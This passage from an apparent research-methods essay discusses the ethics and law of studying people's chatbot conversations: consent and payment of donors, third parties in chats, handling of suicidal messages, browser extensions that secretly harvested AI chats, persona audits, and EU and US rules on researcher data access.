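Payment can also distort consent. Twelve dollars may persuade someone short of money to share things that a richer person would keep private. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, people on average refused to give a chatbot access to their email or search history in return for a $200 subscription, though the offer was hypothetical. The payment rules matter as much as the amount, because if a study requires 100 conversations, a donor with 103 has a reason to leave in the private ones. Researchers can check eligibility before she deletes anything and pay her in full whatever she removes.

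Deciding how long to keep the data is harder. Tran and colleagues mention that WotNot, a chatbot provider, exposed more than 340,000 chat logs through an unprotected cloud system in 2024. If a research archive had a 1% chance of leaking each year, its chance of leaking within ten years would be almost 10%. But a team that deletes the chatbot's replies cannot rescore them with a new judge model. A reasonable compromise is to delete contact details early, keep the text in a secure environment until a date stated in the consent form, and ask donors for consent again before any new use.

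### People who appear in someone else's chats

The diver can consent to sharing what she wrote about her own shoulder, but she can't consent for her sister, whose divorce she also discussed. Removing the sister's name does little to protect her if a reader can work out who the diver is. In Garimella's collection, even ChatGPT's short memory notes sometimes identified other people, and full conversations probably identify many more.

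Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, notes that a Facebook download includes a user's comments on other people's posts but leaves out the posts themselves, because they are not that user's data. A ChatGPT export has no such filter, so if a user pasted in a friend's message to ask what it meant, the file includes the friend's message.

Patients and children need more protection. A therapist who pasted in notes about a patient cannot consent for that patient, and professional secrecy may forbid the donation. Parents tell chatbots about their children's illnesses and troubles at school. A 19-year-old donor may have written some of her messages at 16, so researchers should ask her separately about donating the messages she wrote as a minor.

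The GDPR normally requires an organization that obtains someone's data from another source to inform that person, but it makes an exception for research when this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Contacting everyone mentioned in thousands of donated chats would usually take disproportionate effort, and researchers would first have to identify people they are trying to keep anonymous. Those people could still be harmed if the data leaked. Researchers can limit the harm by asking donors to leave out chats about patients and clients, cutting long pasted passages that the analysis doesn't need, and never quoting passages about anyone but the donor.

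### When a message suggests suicide

A logging panel could record a suicidal message within seconds, while researchers using donated histories might read one months after it was sent. With live recording, panel members may assume that someone at the university is watching and will step in. Before recruiting, the team has to decide whether anyone will read messages as they arrive, and tell members what to expect. If no one will, the consent form should say so plainly and list crisis services. Live monitoring requires a clinician on call, up-to-date contact details for members and permission to use them.

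Software would have to find the messages, and it would make mistakes. In the histories of people who reported harm, 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts were correct. If such messages were a tenth as common in an ordinary panel with the same number of messages and false alarms, about 7 flags would be correct and 12 would be wrong. A person would therefore have to check each flag before anyone called the member or the police. Some members would also hide suicidal thoughts if they knew that a message could lead to a call. The team should accept this and expect its data to undercount suicidal thoughts.

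A message about suicidal thoughts can still require action months after the donor wrote it. Researchers can check whether the donor's latest conversations show the same thoughts, then have a clinician decide whether to contact the donor. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that talking about suicidal thoughts can help people when someone handles the subject with care.

Anonymity can, however, make it impossible for researchers to contact donors. The Human Line Project removed identifiers from some histories before Moore's team saw them. Such an intermediary could keep the key that links code numbers to names and forward messages to donors without identifying them to researchers.

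Moore and colleagues doubt that giving someone a hotline number works for everyone, because many of the participants had repeated crises while messaging. They suggest exploring whether crisis responders could join the chat, which would need the company's cooperation.

### The extensions that copied chats for sale

In December 2025, the security company Koi revealed that eight browser add-ons with more than 8 million users in total had been copying people's AI chats. The largest was Urban VPN Proxy, a free tool for private browsing with about 6 million users on Chrome. It targeted ten AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

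When a user opened one of these sites, the extension copied the network traffic and sent every message and reply to the publisher's servers. It did this even when the user had turned off the VPN and the "AI protection" feature.

The copying began with version 5.5.0 on July 9, 2025. Browsers install such updates automatically, so existing users never saw the new consent prompt. New users read that the extension processed "ChatAI communication" to protect them. According to the privacy policy, the publisher also shared prompts for "marketing analytics purposes", and an affiliated data broker, BiScience, received browsing data. In the Chrome store listing, the developer declared that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. Koi sells software that detects such extensions, so it benefits from publicity, but its report gives version numbers and code details that others can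 check.

Some research recorders copy network traffic in the same way, so the technique alone doesn't separate them from Urban VPN. The treatment of users does:

| | Urban VPN Proxy | Research tools |
|---|---|---|
| Start of collection | On by default after an automatic update | Participants consent first; GESIS Surf stores the consent version with each record |
| Stopping | Only by uninstalling | GESIS Surf has a pause button; PrompTutor lets people turn off collection |
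| What leaves the computer | Every prompt and reply | GESIS Surf filters data before uploading them |
| Who can use the data | The publisher, its affiliated data broker and business partners | The National Internet Observatory admits approved researchers to a secure environment |

A research extension should also ask for consent again whenever an update collects something new, and stop collecting until the participant answers. Published code and an independent security audit are better evidence that an extension can be trusted than a store's approval, which is not enough by itself. Even Urban VPN had a "Featured" badge from Google, which requires a review. Researchers who buy chats from a commercial supplier should ask how it obtained consent, because data from an extension like Urban VPN could otherwise end up in their study.

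### Deceiving a company to protect its users

Scripted audits reveal no real person's conversations, but they deceive a company and may burden its workers. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but Constantin adds that they can see a summary of the user's memories. They could also be given a persona's chats, and would have no way to know that a suicidal user was invented. OpenAI has said it sends some conversations about physical harm for human review, so reviewing a fictional threat could take time away from a real one.

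The ratings help improve the models, so an audit could put false data into training. The effect would be tiny, because the nurse's twelve-week schedule involves 720 sessions, while ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Strain on the people who handle emergencies is the greater concern, because there are far fewer of them.

Auditors can reduce both problems by turning off the setting that lets a company train on their chats. Anthropic told reporters that it uses human review for users who have that setting on, so leaving it off should keep Claude audits away from reviewers. Auditors can also avoid writing threats against other people and give the company a list of the invented accounts when the study ends.

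Invented users are useful mainly because they spare real people from harm. To learn whether months of intimate conversation make a chatbot more likely to encourage self-harm, researchers would otherwise have to watch real people at risk or wait for victims to come forward. For questions like this, deceiving a company in a limited way is easier to defend than either alternative. The deception is harder to justify for harmless subjects such as restaurant recommendations, because paid volunteers can ask those questions from their own accounts.

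### Terms of service and US law

Sock-puppet accounts usually break a company's rules. In 2025, OpenAI's terms required accurate registration details and banned extracting output automatically. Anthropic's consumer terms banned bots and scripts unless the company permitted them. Pasting messages by hand avoids the restrictions on automation, but registering under a false name still breaks OpenAI's rule on accurate details. A company that discovers the breach can close the accounts or sue.

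In the United States, researchers have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against accessing computers without authorization. Sandvig, whose team described the sock-puppet audit in 2014, joined other researchers in challenging the law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court ruled that creating fake accounts for research would not violate the law merely because a website's terms forbade such accounts. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

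Researchers seem unlikely to be prosecuted for an ordinary persona audit, but they have a weaker defense if they evade a technical block, for example by returning after a ban. In either case, the chatbot's provider could still sue them for breach of contract.

Extensions that record chats with the user's permission also carry legal risk. Nicholas describes scraping (automatically copying data from web pages) as a legal gray area and warns that the cost of defending even a frivolous lawsuit can make researchers abandon a project. When he compared companies' terms in 2024, they differed on whether users owned the replies they received, which could affect a donor's right to share those replies.

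### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observer

Users' permission can offer a data donation project little protection from the platform. In 2021, Facebook shut down New York University's Ad Observer, a browser extension with which Facebook users donated the political ads they saw, even though its code was public and independent reviewers had checked its privacy and security. According to Nicholas, Facebook argued that the extension violated the company's terms and a privacy order it had agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

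The FTC replied that the order did not forbid the project and criticized Facebook for using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". Facebook made a similar argument about the GDPR when it stopped AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, from collecting Instagram recommendations that users had agreed to share. Members of the US Congress proposed several bills to protect such research.

The FTC's letter removed one of Facebook's justifications but gave researchers no right of access. A chatbot company could also cite privacy to block research, and its argument would be stronger because chats are more personal than political ads. If a study of drift were shut down in month five, researchers would have no month-twelve data to compare with their earlier results. Collecting exports from panel members throughout the study would limit the loss.

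### The right of access in Europe

In the European Union, the GDPR's right of access makes it harder for a company to block exports, and it may also cover data that the standard export omits. A memory summary that describes the diver's health and hobbies is personal data about her, so in principle she could request it. The GDPR protects only real people, so invented users have no such rights. TikTok did supply data on Mosnar and colleagues' bot accounts, but another company might refuse.

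In March 2026, the Court of Justice ruled in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) that a company can reject even a person's first data access request if it is abusive. The ruling is unlikely to affect donors much because, as Heuking's *Update Data Protection No. 240* (2026) explains, the company must show that the person made the request solely to create grounds for a damages claim. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU* describes this burden of proof as high.

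The Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments to EU digital law, would change the GDPR to let companies refuse or charge for a request for personal data when someone abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data", in the wording quoted by Mondaq. A company might call it abuse when a person requests her chats to give them to researchers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarizes an opinion on the proposal that would instead make refusal depend on abusive intent, which would protect donors better.

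Neither version is law yet. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

### Whether the Digital Services Act covers chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these search engines on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), and the extra duties apply from January 2027. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, it is the first generative AI service to come under these rules.

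It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the access rules cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Most people mainly use ordinary chat, which does not always search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and has not settled the status of chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as a system related to search, whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess. However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messages. Nicholas also suggested that regulators might treat chatbot conversations as private communication, which the access rules exclude.

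The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two kinds of access to data from online services. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can obtain data that are publicly accessible on a service's interface. These data would be of little use for studying drift, because most chats are private. Researchers who pass a vetting process can request other data if they study systemic risks, which include harm to mental well-being. AlgorithmWatch is using the vetted route to investigate Google's AI-generated search summaries.

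A vetted team studying drift could start by asking OpenAI for the dates on which it changed ChatGPT's models, system prompts and memory, and for the rate of a behavior such as flattery in accounts of different ages. This data would help separate the effects of OpenAI's changes from the effects of context built up in an account, without exposing anyone's conversations. OpenAI might still object that the data would reveal trade secrets, and nobody has yet tested such a request.

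### Proposals for safe harbors and company-run access

A safe harbor is a promise, by law or by a company, not to punish researchers whose work meets certain conditions. Nicholas asks lawmakers to protect researchers who record chats in good faith with users' permission. He also wants lawmakers to assure companies that allowing chat-recording tools won't count as a privacy violation, which would remove the excuse Facebook used.

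A legal protection based on user permission would cover a logging panel but not a persona audit, which has no real user to give permission. Auditors would need a separate commitment from the company not to sue them or close registered test accounts. A company that knows which accounts are tests could treat them differently, so an independent body could hold the list and reveal an account only when the company moves to close it or a safety team responds to an emergency.

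Nicholas proposes that companies run a research API through which users could share their chats with approved researchers and withdraw permission at any time. An API that supplied only a user's prompts, or only their last five conversations, would be useless for tracking drift. He adds that companies should not be able to veto findings or impose nondisclosure agreements on them, and that neutral outsiders should help approve projects.

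Companies have serious objections. Someone could pose as a researcher to obtain chats, and the Urban VPN case shows that stolen chats have a market. Competitors could also use chats to copy a model. Nicholas cites a Berkeley team that trained an open model on 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations for about $300. The team used GPT-4 as the judge and estimated that the model reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

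Other industries have dealt with comparable risks. US drug companies share clinical trial data under government supervision, and utilities share records of electricity use without exposing customers. A chatbot company could use a clean room, a monitored environment where researchers can analyze data but not remove them. It could also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to hide any one person's contribution. This works for measuring the monthly rate of flattery across millions of accounts, but is poorly suited to following one person's history, which the noise is meant to hide.

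Another reply to the privacy objection is that OpenAI already lets contractors read chats after removing usernames and filtering out personal details. Approved researchers could work under stricter versions of the same conditions. But OpenAI acknowledges that sensitive details can get past the filter, and most users probably don't know that contractors read chats. Under Nicholas's research API, users would opt in and so would know about the researchers' access, but the data would again come only from volunteers.
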